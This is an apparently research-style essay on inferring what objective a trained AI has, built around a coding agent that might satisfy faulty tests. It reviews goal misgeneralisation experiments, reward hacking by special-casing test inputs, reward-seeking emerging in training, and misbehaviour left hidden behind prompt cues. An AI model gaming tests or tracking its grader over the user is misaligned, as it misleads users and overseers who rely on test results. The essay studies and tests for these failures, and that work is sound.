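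That is close to the *dispositional* answer, that a system's objective depends on what it would do in unobserved cases. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' dispositional definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. By this definition, a purely cached controller isn't an agent.

A glass is brittle before anyone drops it. Similarly, an agent that has met only ordinary bugs may already be disposed to print "None" on an invoice to satisfy a faulty test. If so, Premise 2 is true, and there is a fact about the agent that its record doesn't show.

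### Mechanism and scepticism

The *mechanistic* answer is that the objective depends on which internal variable causes the choice. Suppose the agent's network contains one estimate of whether a patch will work and another of whether it will pass. On ordinary bugs the two estimates agree. If the first estimate causes the choice, the agent has the intended controller, and changing that estimate while leaving the other alone would change the patch it submits. If neither estimate affects the choice, the controller may be cached. Premise 2 is also true on this answer, and the controllers differ even while the agent is fixing an ordinary bug.

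The *sceptical* answer is that there is no fact about which objective a system has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a measurement of goal-directedness only shows how well some formal model fits a system, partly because goals come in endlessly many versions. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may or may not want cheese that it can't eat until later. Similarly, the coding agent may want the program to work for this user, for every user, or just until the user closes the bug report. On the sceptical view, the agent has no single true objective for its choices to establish.

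I think this argument proves less than it seems to.

Each question about the mouse has an answer that someone could find by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal. How finely to describe the goal remains open, but very different goals are still distinct even when it is uncertain which of several similar goals a system has. For example, an agent that submits a working patch it knows will fail the tests isn't aiming to pass them, whichever version of "a working program" it wants.

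Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that anyone can read goals from a system's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognise it, though they accept that the classifier may be at fault. Xu and Rivera had more success using the internal activity of language models. Their classifier could separate models trained on one random token (a word or piece of a word) per text from models trained on every token, even on a second dataset. But these models differed in how much feedback they got, and detecting that difference doesn't identify a goal.

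The classifier's failure doesn't refute the mechanistic answer, which requires only that a particular variable causes the choice within a given network. Different networks may encode the same goal differently.

### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that separates behaviour from mechanism as far as possible. It holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Since people can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, a very large team could in principle list every string in which one party's replies are all sensible. The machine then works as follows:

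1. The human types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the listed strings that begin with the conversation so far.
3. It picks one at random and types the next sentence in it.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything the human could type. Block nevertheless says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He rules out only certain mechanisms, such as the lookup, and allows that Martians who think very differently from us could be intelligent.

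Block wrote about intelligence, but we can build a similar table for patches. It lists every combination of bug report, program and test suite up to some length, with the patch an ideal engineer would submit for the user's sake. The table includes faulty and weak test suites, so its patches match an intended controller's in every conflict case within its range.

On the dispositional answer, the table therefore has the same objective as the intended controller. An interpreter will probably agree, since "it submits whatever works" predicts every entry in a few words. Orseau and colleagues accept a similar result for one of the networks in the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. On the mechanistic answer, the table has no objective, because the lookup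 uses no estimate of whether a patch works. Only the engineers who filled in the table had an objective. A sceptic can take the disagreement as more evidence that the answer depends on the observer's model.

A developer who only wants to predict patches within the table's range can treat the table as an intended controller and predict them just as accurately. The table has no entries outside that range, so it doesn't resemble an intended controller there.

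No real system could be such a table. On a rough estimate that Block discusses, an hour's conversation would need $10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. But the physical limit matters for a network with billions of parameters, because if it handles a vast range of new bugs well, it must be computing its patches rather than looking them up. It might still compute them from surface features of the bug report, without predicting what the patches will do.

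### Separating what a system wants from how well it pursues it

As with the cached controller earlier, an observer can describe any policy as optimal by inventing a reward for whatever the system does. If that were enough for having an objective, a falling stone would have the objective of falling exactly as it does.

An interpreter can avoid this by penalizing complexity. In the balloon experiment, a device has one of four moves assigned to each of 24 combinations of its last move and the cell in front of it, so specifying a device takes 48 bits. Specifying one of four balloons takes 2. A reward function that rewards the device for following its own rules would also take 48 bits, so calling the device an agent does not shorten the description. The invented objective fails on the dispositional answer because the system would make the same moves even if they had different effects, and on the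 mechanistic answer because nothing inside the system corresponds to the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a problem that these replies don't fully solve. When the agent is known to be rational, observing it in enough environments can remove much of the ambiguity about its reward. They drop that assumption and suppose that an observer knows a person's complete policy. The observer wants to split it into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is whatever turns the reward into choices, biases and mistakes included. A pair fits if

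$$p(R) = \pi$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. Every reward function fits with some planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Suppose a coding agent submits the working patch in every possible case. At least three accounts fit all its behaviour:

| What it wants | How it chooses | What it submits |
|---|---|---|
| working programs | the patch it rates highest | the working patch |
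| broken programs | the patch it rates lowest | the working patch |
| nothing | a fixed rule | the working patch |

Preferring the simplest account doesn't show which one is right. A short program can work out an agent's policy from any sensible account of the agent, and another can turn that policy into the crude account "it wants to do exactly what it does". The crude account is therefore never much longer than the sensible one. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the second row, also adds very little length. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these points for any programming language that can express such steps briefly. They also argue, without proof, that the sensible account of a human being is considerably more complex than the crude ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong account.

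They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply them. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

The definitions of the three controllers already contain an assumption of this kind. The intended controller acts on what it *expects* to work, which excludes an agent that wants broken programs and always picks the patch it rates lowest. But an agent that prints "None" on an invoice might be tracking the verdict, or it might want a working program and wrongly believe that the user needs the word there. To distinguish these cases, a tester also needs evidence that the agent knows which patch works.

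Looking inside the system may help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem takes only the policy as given. If raising the agent's estimate that a patch works makes it more likely to submit that patch, we know what drives the choice and in which direction. We could still redescribe the agent as wanting the patch to fail and acting against that desire, but we would make the same predictions.

### What the frog is snapping at

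Philosophers have a long-running dispute about a simpler system. A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and usually gets fed because such things are usually flies. Is the frog's visual signal about flies, food or dark specks? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out several answers, most of which depend on what evolution selected the frog's systems to do:

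- Ruth Millikan's answer is frog food. The frog's prey-catching system helped ancestral frogs to survive only when there was food where they snapped.
- Karen Neander's answer is something small, dark and moving. The visual system responds to those features and can't detect nutrition, so evolution can't have selected it for responding to nutrition.
- Fred Dretske holds that a signal represents what it has the function of indicating. His own example was a bacterium whose tiny magnets guide it to water without oxygen, and he admitted that their function might be to indicate either that water or magnetic north. In 1986 he proposed that determinate content requires an ability to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. By that standard, a frog with one fixed way of detecting prey would have no determinate target. He later dropped this as a general requirement.
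- Jerry Fodor uses the frog as an objection to all such theories. If flies and dark specks reliably go together where frogs evolved, snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other, so he thinks selection can't decide between them.

A common reply to Fodor is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals to survive. This reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because frogs got food by detecting specks, so both the detecting and the eating helped them to survive.

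The coding agent's training has the same structure. Its patches earned reward by passing the tests, and they usually passed because they worked. But the same history could have produced any of the three controllers. A simple application of Millikan's theory to training would give all three the same target, probably passing the tests, because passing led training to strengthen them. Neander's question about what the system responds to is closer to what a developer needs to know.

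Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called *kimu* that like the sight of red and climb a hill every morning to enjoy it, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in their brains means something like "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk over to it. The flag creates a conflict case, because approaching red now leads the kimu toward the snorf. We can predict that they will approach the flag even if philosophers still disagree about whether they have misrepresented anything.

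### Differences that never show

Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who would credit a robot that behaves like a speaker of a language with the same implicit knowledge as a human speaker, however different its internal mechanisms. Block takes Dummett to mean that internal processing matters only if it affects actual or potential behaviour. On that view, if two controllers would always act alike, it doesn't matter which one a system has.

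A developer can accept that and still care about the difference between the controllers, because potential behaviour includes what the agent would do with a faulty test suite. The difference is harmless in practice only if conflict cases never arise, or are too rare and minor to matter. The developer would have to show this separately, because a record of matching choices isn't evidence about which situations the system will meet.

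This is harder for a coding agent than for a narrow tool whose inputs never change. Even if only one task in 100,000 is a conflict case, an agent that handles a million tasks will meet ten on average. To be 95% confident that conflict cases are rarer than one in 100,000, a developer would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen tasks and find none. Someone would have to examine whether each patch works for the user rather than rely on the test suite, because a weak suite passes the broken patch.

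Even then, the result would cover only the kind of tasks in the sample. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing systems in realistic simulations instead of trying to measure their goals, but they acknowledge that the way people use AI agents keeps changing, so a simulation that is realistic now may not stay relevant. If the shop later replaces its test suite or starts importing customer records from another company, the agent may meet its first conflict case on a task that looks ordinary.

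## Which controller training produces when the data do not decide

When several policies earn the same reward in training, which one the system learns depends on the training process's *inductive bias*, its tendency to arrive at some policies rather than others that fit the data equally well. This bias arises partly because a network detects some features more easily than others, learns some rules with less training, and has an architecture that suits some computations better than others. The order of the training stages can also matter, as can the *random seed*, a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting parameters.

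### Equal scores, different models

Much of the early evidence came from models that classify images. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data (examples from the training distribution that weren't used in training). They trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies classified about 75.9% of the held-out photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

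The researchers then gave the copies *stress tests*, with inputs that differed from the training data in specific ways. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's held-out score did little to predict its accuracy on the stress tests. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test.

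D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a failure that the training data encourage. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so the best-scoring model had to use them, and retraining with a new seed wouldn't have helped. Similarly, an evaluator's learnable mistakes push every capable agent towards the same wrong answers. Ordinary bugs don't favour one controller over another, so two coding agents from the same training process could end up with different controllers.

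### The coin at the end of the level

The CoinRun experiment tests this in an agent that acts. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which also ends the episode. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, too varied for it to succeed by memorising a few routes. The coin was at the right-hand end of every level, next to a wall.

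When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin still had some effect on its behaviour, since the agent missed it less often than it would have missed an invisible one.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and doing it in more levels reduced the failure further. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes 2% as enough to prevent the failure in this game. The reward for the coin was correct throughout, so the improvement came from adding cases in which reaching the coin and reaching the end required different actions.

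The first agent might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. To find out which, the researchers replaced the wall with one the agent could pass through. They also looked at the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Training uses these estimates to adjust the *actor*, the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. But the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, whereas anyone who inferred its objective from the critic would have expected it to stop.

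An intended controller would have gone to the coin, and so would a proxy-tracking controller that knew what earned reward, because the game rewarded only the coin. A proxy-tracking controller could have run past the coin only if it wrongly expected the reward to be at the end.

This leaves two simpler explanations, a goal of getting as far right as possible or a stored response such as running right and jumping when something is in the way. The network had no memory of earlier frames, so any stored response would have to be a reaction to the current frame, not a memorised sequence of moves. Running through the wall fits both explanations. A level that ends on the left could show whether the agent was trying to reach the end, but it couldn't easily distinguish a goal of moving right from a habit of doing so.

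### Shields, keys and unnecessary questions

The term "goal misgeneralisation" doesn't specify which controller training has produced, either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, without requiring the model to represent the goal internally.

In one experiment, an agent moves around a grid, gaining 1 point for each apple and losing 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy the next monster that hits it. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It collected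 more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent.

The agent with short episodes had received rewards for apples but never for shields. Its training therefore contained the information needed to distinguish the two goals, but the agent could do well without using it. It collected fewer shields once the monsters were gone, so its behaviour did not fully match either goal. It may have had a weak goal of owning shields, or a habit of picking them up that was stronger when monsters were in view.

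Langosco and colleagues got a similar result with keys. Their agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had. An agent planning to open chests would have no use for those pictures. The agent may have learned to pursue keys because they were a more frequent sign of progress than chests, which made collecting them easier to learn.

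Training isn't necessary for this kind of failure. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples. Each showed the model requesting the values of two unknowns and then evaluating an expression. When they told it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted both the rule "ask for what you need" and the rule "ask something, then answer".

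### Colour, shape and luck

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, so it seemed to have learned to seek a colour rather than a shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this result by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents, each with a different random seed, to find a yellow line. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the alternative was a green line, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem. Both groups navigated the maze competently.

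Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the network receives colours. Each image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to find the yellow line using either grid. If it relies on the red grid, it has difficulty detecting a green line and goes to the yellow gem. If it relies on the green grid, it can see both objects, and the green line looks like the one from training. The apparent preference for shape may thus result from an arbitrary choice between colour grids.

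To check this, they tested whether agents that preferred a green line to a red one also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The agents did tend to, but the first preference accounted for only about 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape too.

Only one of 512 agents trained to find a white line was both highly capable and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line. A developer who trained a single agent might get that one and couldn't tell from its training score. Large models may have similar rare exceptions, but as Ramanauskas and Şimşek note, retraining a frontier model hundreds of times to look for them isn't feasible.

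### How many conflict cases training needs

In CoinRun, making conflict cases 2% of training had a large effect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines when a small share is enough. As before, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of distinguishing levels in training and after deployment, $C$ is how far pursuing the proxy can fall short in such a level, and returns run from 0 to 1. Training stops at some policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

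According to Theorem 1, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy after deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the true goal. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average in training, which is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$, so the standard objective doesn't exclude it. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, this policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 after deployment.

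Theorem 2 concerns an objective that does. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible return there and the return that the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

*Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose worst regret, over all possible levels, is smallest. In effect, an adversary chooses the training levels to make the policy's regret as large as possible. If the policy pursues the proxy, the adversary can fill training with conflict cases, so it no longer matters that they were rare.

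The proof assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level that the adversary could have chosen, including any such level it meets after deployment. The guarantee does not cover other levels.

The paper tests both objectives in three grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze:

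- In the first, the mouse earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the proxy is reaching the top-left corner, where the cheese usually is.
- In the second, the proxy is reaching a dish that usually holds the cheese.
- In the third, the mouse needs keys to open rewarding chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests.

Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid the failure in the first and third worlds. About 1% was enough in the second. The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

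The regret-based methods keep a store of levels in which the current policy seems to have high regret, and train on those more often. In the corner world, all of them prevented the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method also edits stored levels to make similar ones. Given the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three worlds at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

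Without that information, a method has to estimate the best return from the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. This failed in the third world, where the editing method did worse than ordinary training. An agent that overcollects keys rarely gets a high return where chests are scarce, so the method underestimates both the best possible return and the agent's regret. The methods also can't replay distinguishing levels if none ever appear, unless their edits can turn an agreeing level into a distinguishing one.

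All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, which is reasonable for cheese in a maze but not for a coding agent with a faulty or weak test suite. Cases where the tests give the wrong verdict penalise the intended controller, so its measured regret there is high. An adversary would therefore seek out these cases and train the agent to follow the wrong verdict. Better training records wouldn't help the adversary avoid them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, shows that if the checker is the only source of feedback on correctness, even a complete record of the responses, verdicts, probabilities and gradients isn't enough to identify the correct responses.

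### Goals from earlier training

Developers usually train large models in several stages, each with a different objective. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied on a small scale how an early stage affects what an agent pursues later. They trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained some of them further to find a different object. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, which gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

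They tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that were absent from training. The agents could have behaved erratically, since training hadn't asked them to choose between objects. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

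Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. This figure measures how well some of an agent's choices predict the rest, not how well its training predicts its choices.

Shape usually had more influence than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw in their maze. Brown and Young connect this to their type of network, which earlier research had found tends to favour shape. But Langosco and colleagues also used a network of this broad type, so the architecture alone doesn't determine which feature an agent will follow. Agents also kept preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features the second goal lacked.

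Brown and Young introduce *latent policy gradients* to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. They represent the 4.8-million-parameter agent by ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, and simulate how training would change these numbers. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the numbers for its colour and shape, and training raises the goal's value to a fixed target by increasing both numbers equally.

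Suppose the target is 4 and all the numbers start at 0. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 2 each. If the next goal is a blue cross, its value is already 2, so training adds only 2 more, 1 to "blue" and 1 to "cross".

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

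The agent remains attracted to red through the second stage. The repeated shape gains value, and because it already provides much of the required value, the agent learns less about blue than it would have from the blue cross alone. Brown and Young observed all three effects in their agents. Their full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and training on one feature to affect the value of another.

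The model predicted preferences better than the alternatives tested, using 57 fitted settings shared by 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It also predicted the behaviour of agents with two stages of training after being fitted only to agents with one. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to have had a fairly small effect overall. Some of what looks like an effect of training history may also be luck, because each agent had only one seed, and the seed alone changed the preferences of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents.

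Consistent scores don't show that an agent represents a goal. An agent that moved towards whichever picture it had learned to find most attractive would also choose consistently, and Brown and Young were partly inspired by psychological models of such learning. The results do suggest that multi-stage training is less likely to produce the intended controller by default. If a coding agent first learns to please a grader and later trains on tasks where pleasing the grader and helping the user coincide, the second stage may leave the first motive in place.

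### When training on many tasks favours reward-seeking

Whether a language model comes to think about its grader may depend on how quickly it can learn to do without such thinking. Suppose it reasons about the grader in a share $p$ of its attempts at some task. Those attempts earn $r$ on average, and attempts that rely on methods specific to the task earn $l$. The average reward is

$$J = p\,r + (1-p)\,l$$

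Training can increase it by making reasoning about the grader more common or by improving the task-specific methods. Write $x$ for the log-odds of $p$, which is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $y$ for the log-odds of $l$. The strength of the push on each is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = p(1-p)(r-l), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial y} = (1-p)\,l(1-l)$$

If $p = 0.001$, $r = 0.8$ and $l = 0.4$, the push towards reasoning about the grader is about 0.0004, and the push towards better methods is about 0.24, 600 times as strong. Although reasoning about the grader earns twice as much, it is so rare that training hardly reinforces it. By the time it could become common, the task-specific methods may have improved enough to earn as much.

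Now suppose the model trains on 1,000 tasks, with equal practice on each. If the habit of reasoning about the grader carries over perfectly between tasks and the task-specific methods don't carry over at all, the pushes on the habit add up to about 0.4, while each task-specific method gets a push of 0.24. Reasoning about the grader now grows faster. The two would grow equally fast at 600 tasks, or at 6,000 if the habit started out ten times rarer.

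The numbers are invented, and the assumptions favour reward-seeking. Good debugging habits also carry over between tasks, and a model that already writes working programs may gain nothing by thinking about thorough tests. In that case $r$ equals $l$, and training doesn't strengthen the habit of thinking about them, however many tasks there are. The calculation mainly shows that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge if the model already thinks about graders fairly often, if doing so increases its reward, and if it helps across many tasks that otherwise have little in common. Højmark and colleagues' measurements on OpenAI's o3 training are consistent with reward-seeking emerging in practice, but the calculation can't show how much of it came from task variety.

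### Teaching different lessons with the same answers

Training can also make a model more likely to hack its tests without rewarding a single hack. Ariana Azarbal and co-authors demonstrated this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They used programming tasks in which a test could be wrong. The hack was to write code that treated the test's input as a special case, so that it passed without solving the problem properly. The experiment had three steps:

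1. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to solve the tasks under a prompt that encouraged hacking, and generated ten attempts at each.
2. They kept only attempts that didn't hack, using a language model as judge and checking many of them by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained models to reproduce those examples, without the prompt that had encouraged hacking.

This training increased hacking, even though every final answer in it was honest. The likely reason is that the examples also contained the model's written reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. The model may have learned to think about the tests as well as to write honest code, and this thinking sometimes led to a hack on new tasks.

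Training on GPT-4o-mini's examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. All three still hacked more than they did after training that kept the original prompt. Because this effect appeared in models other than the one that wrote the examples, it can't depend entirely on hidden patterns that only that model would pick up.

Turner counted the result as support for his view that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it. Another commenter pointed out that this conflates two claims. Training on a piece of reasoning clearly makes the model more likely to write it again, but may not strengthen the computation that originally produced it, because the parameters move in whichever direction most easily makes the text more probable. Training on the final answers alone would be a useful check, and Azarbal agreed, but the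 experiment didn't include it, so it is unclear whether the hacking came from the written reasoning or from something subtler in the answers.

Inoculation prompting also changes the prompt that accompanies an answer in training, but does so to keep the model from learning undesired behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on examples that included such behaviour. Where the examples contained code written only to pass the given tests, they changed the prompts to ask for code that works on those tests and fails on other inputs. They then tested the models without this request. Across four settings, the models learned less of the undesired behaviour and kept most of the desired skills.

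Because the bad behaviour then counts as following instructions, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it responds to other requests. Wichers and colleagues also found that a prompt works better if it already elicits the bad behaviour strongly before training, which fits this explanation because training then has less of the behaviour left to add.

A model that behaves well in standard tests may still misbehave under other prompts. Training a language model on examples of insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions too. Tan and colleagues found that adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training, a method called inoculation, reduced this wider effect in standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeats the training with GPT-4.1 and tests the resulting models under a range of prompts. Bad behaviour under the "evil" prompt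 proves little, because that prompt asks for it, but the models also misbehaved under some harmless prompts. For those models, inoculation had made the bad behaviour depend on a cue in the prompt instead of removing it, and a test that used only the standard prompt would have missed it.

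## Tests in which the signals disagree

A tester can turn a case where the signals agree into one where they conflict by changing only one signal. For the invoice bug, the tester might edit the test suite so that it wrongly expects the word "None", while keeping the program, the bug and the two patches the same. If the agent now consistently submits a different patch, its choice depends on the tests.

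### Building a conflict test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the controllers that could explain the agent's record, including dull ones such as "submit the shorter patch".
2. Find cases in which those controllers would submit different patches, and write down each prediction before running the agent.
3. Check that the agent can produce each patch and knows what each would lead to.
4. Repeat the test with other bugs, programs and wordings.

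The third step is easy to skip. If the agent submits the patch that works for the user but fails the faulty test, it may have put the user first, or it may have missed the word "None" and expected its patch to pass. A proxy-tracking controller that misreads the tests makes the same choice as an intended controller. The tester can check by asking the agent in a separate session which patch would pass, and by giving it tasks where it has a clear reason to write the other patch.

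Repeating the test with different cases guards against a result that depends on the quirks of one case. But if the working patch is also the shorter one every time, a preference for short patches would explain the result just as well.

### One object's shape with another's texture

Image classifiers provide a simple example. An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both the cat's shape and the texture of its fur, so a network that labels it correctly could be using either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested which cue networks trained on ImageNet photographs used. They first removed the texture, leaving only black silhouettes or outlines. The networks did much worse than people, but this might have been only because the pictures looked so different from the training photographs.

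They therefore made images in which shape and texture indicated different objects, using an algorithm that repaints one picture in the texture of another. One image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, using only pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

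When people's answers matched one of the two cues, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks.

The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. The new network chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture had not changed, so the first network's preference for texture must have come largely from its training data, where texture was often enough to predict the label. For example, a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

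A network that recognises the source pictures may not recognise both cues after mixing. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of their mixed images seemed hard for people and networks alike. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem, including an image in which elephant texture makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable. When convolutional networks (the type that Geirhos and colleagues tested) could answer with any label they had learned, they named the shape on only 4% of the images, the texture on 21%, and neither on most.

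The usual score counts only the answers that match a cue, so it doesn't show how often a network matches neither. A network that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets the same score as one that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. Kim and colleagues made new images with clearer cues and measured both how well a network uses each cue and which it prefers. Similarly, someone testing a coding agent should report how often it submitted neither expected patch.

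How much later models rely on shape depends on how researchers train them. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard networks still mostly follow texture on a new set of conflict images, while networks trained with guidance from language follow shape much more. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same score as Geirhos and colleagues and reports a similar shift after training that imitates the development of human vision. Kim and colleagues warn that this score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures.

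### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To test whether a language model tracks its evaluator, a tester can change what the model believes the evaluator wants. If the model does track its evaluator, its behaviour should then change. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research do this with *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They write thousands of documents as though some claim were true, then train the model on them until it treats the claim as fact.

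Højmark and colleagues first tried changing the model's beliefs about only one party at a time. Suppose the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, which build a list in one line of Python, over loops that add items one by one. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. It may also have inferred from the grader's preference that users want comprehensions, and be trying to please them. The researchers call this inference *belief transfer*.

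After reading about a fictional European Union law that required comprehensions, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and began using comprehensions. Models trained to please different parties all changed their behaviour by about the same amount, so the test could not distinguish between them.

The solution was to give a second party the opposite preference. The method works as follows:

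1. Choose a pair of coding styles that work equally well, such as comprehensions and loops, or single and double quotation marks.
2. Choose two authorities, such as the grader and the users. The other authorities in the study are OpenAI's leadership and European Union law, which serves as a control because it should matter little in coding tasks.
3. Write about 4,600 documents for each authority, such as news articles, internal memos and blog posts. These describe what the authority prefers and never how AI models behave, so that the model has no behaviour to imitate.
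4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the users prefer loops. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
5. Give both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The three controllers should then behave differently:

| What guides the choice | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions |
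|---|---|---|
| What the users want | loops | comprehensions |
| What the grader rewards | comprehensions | loops |
| A stored coding habit | usual style | usual style |

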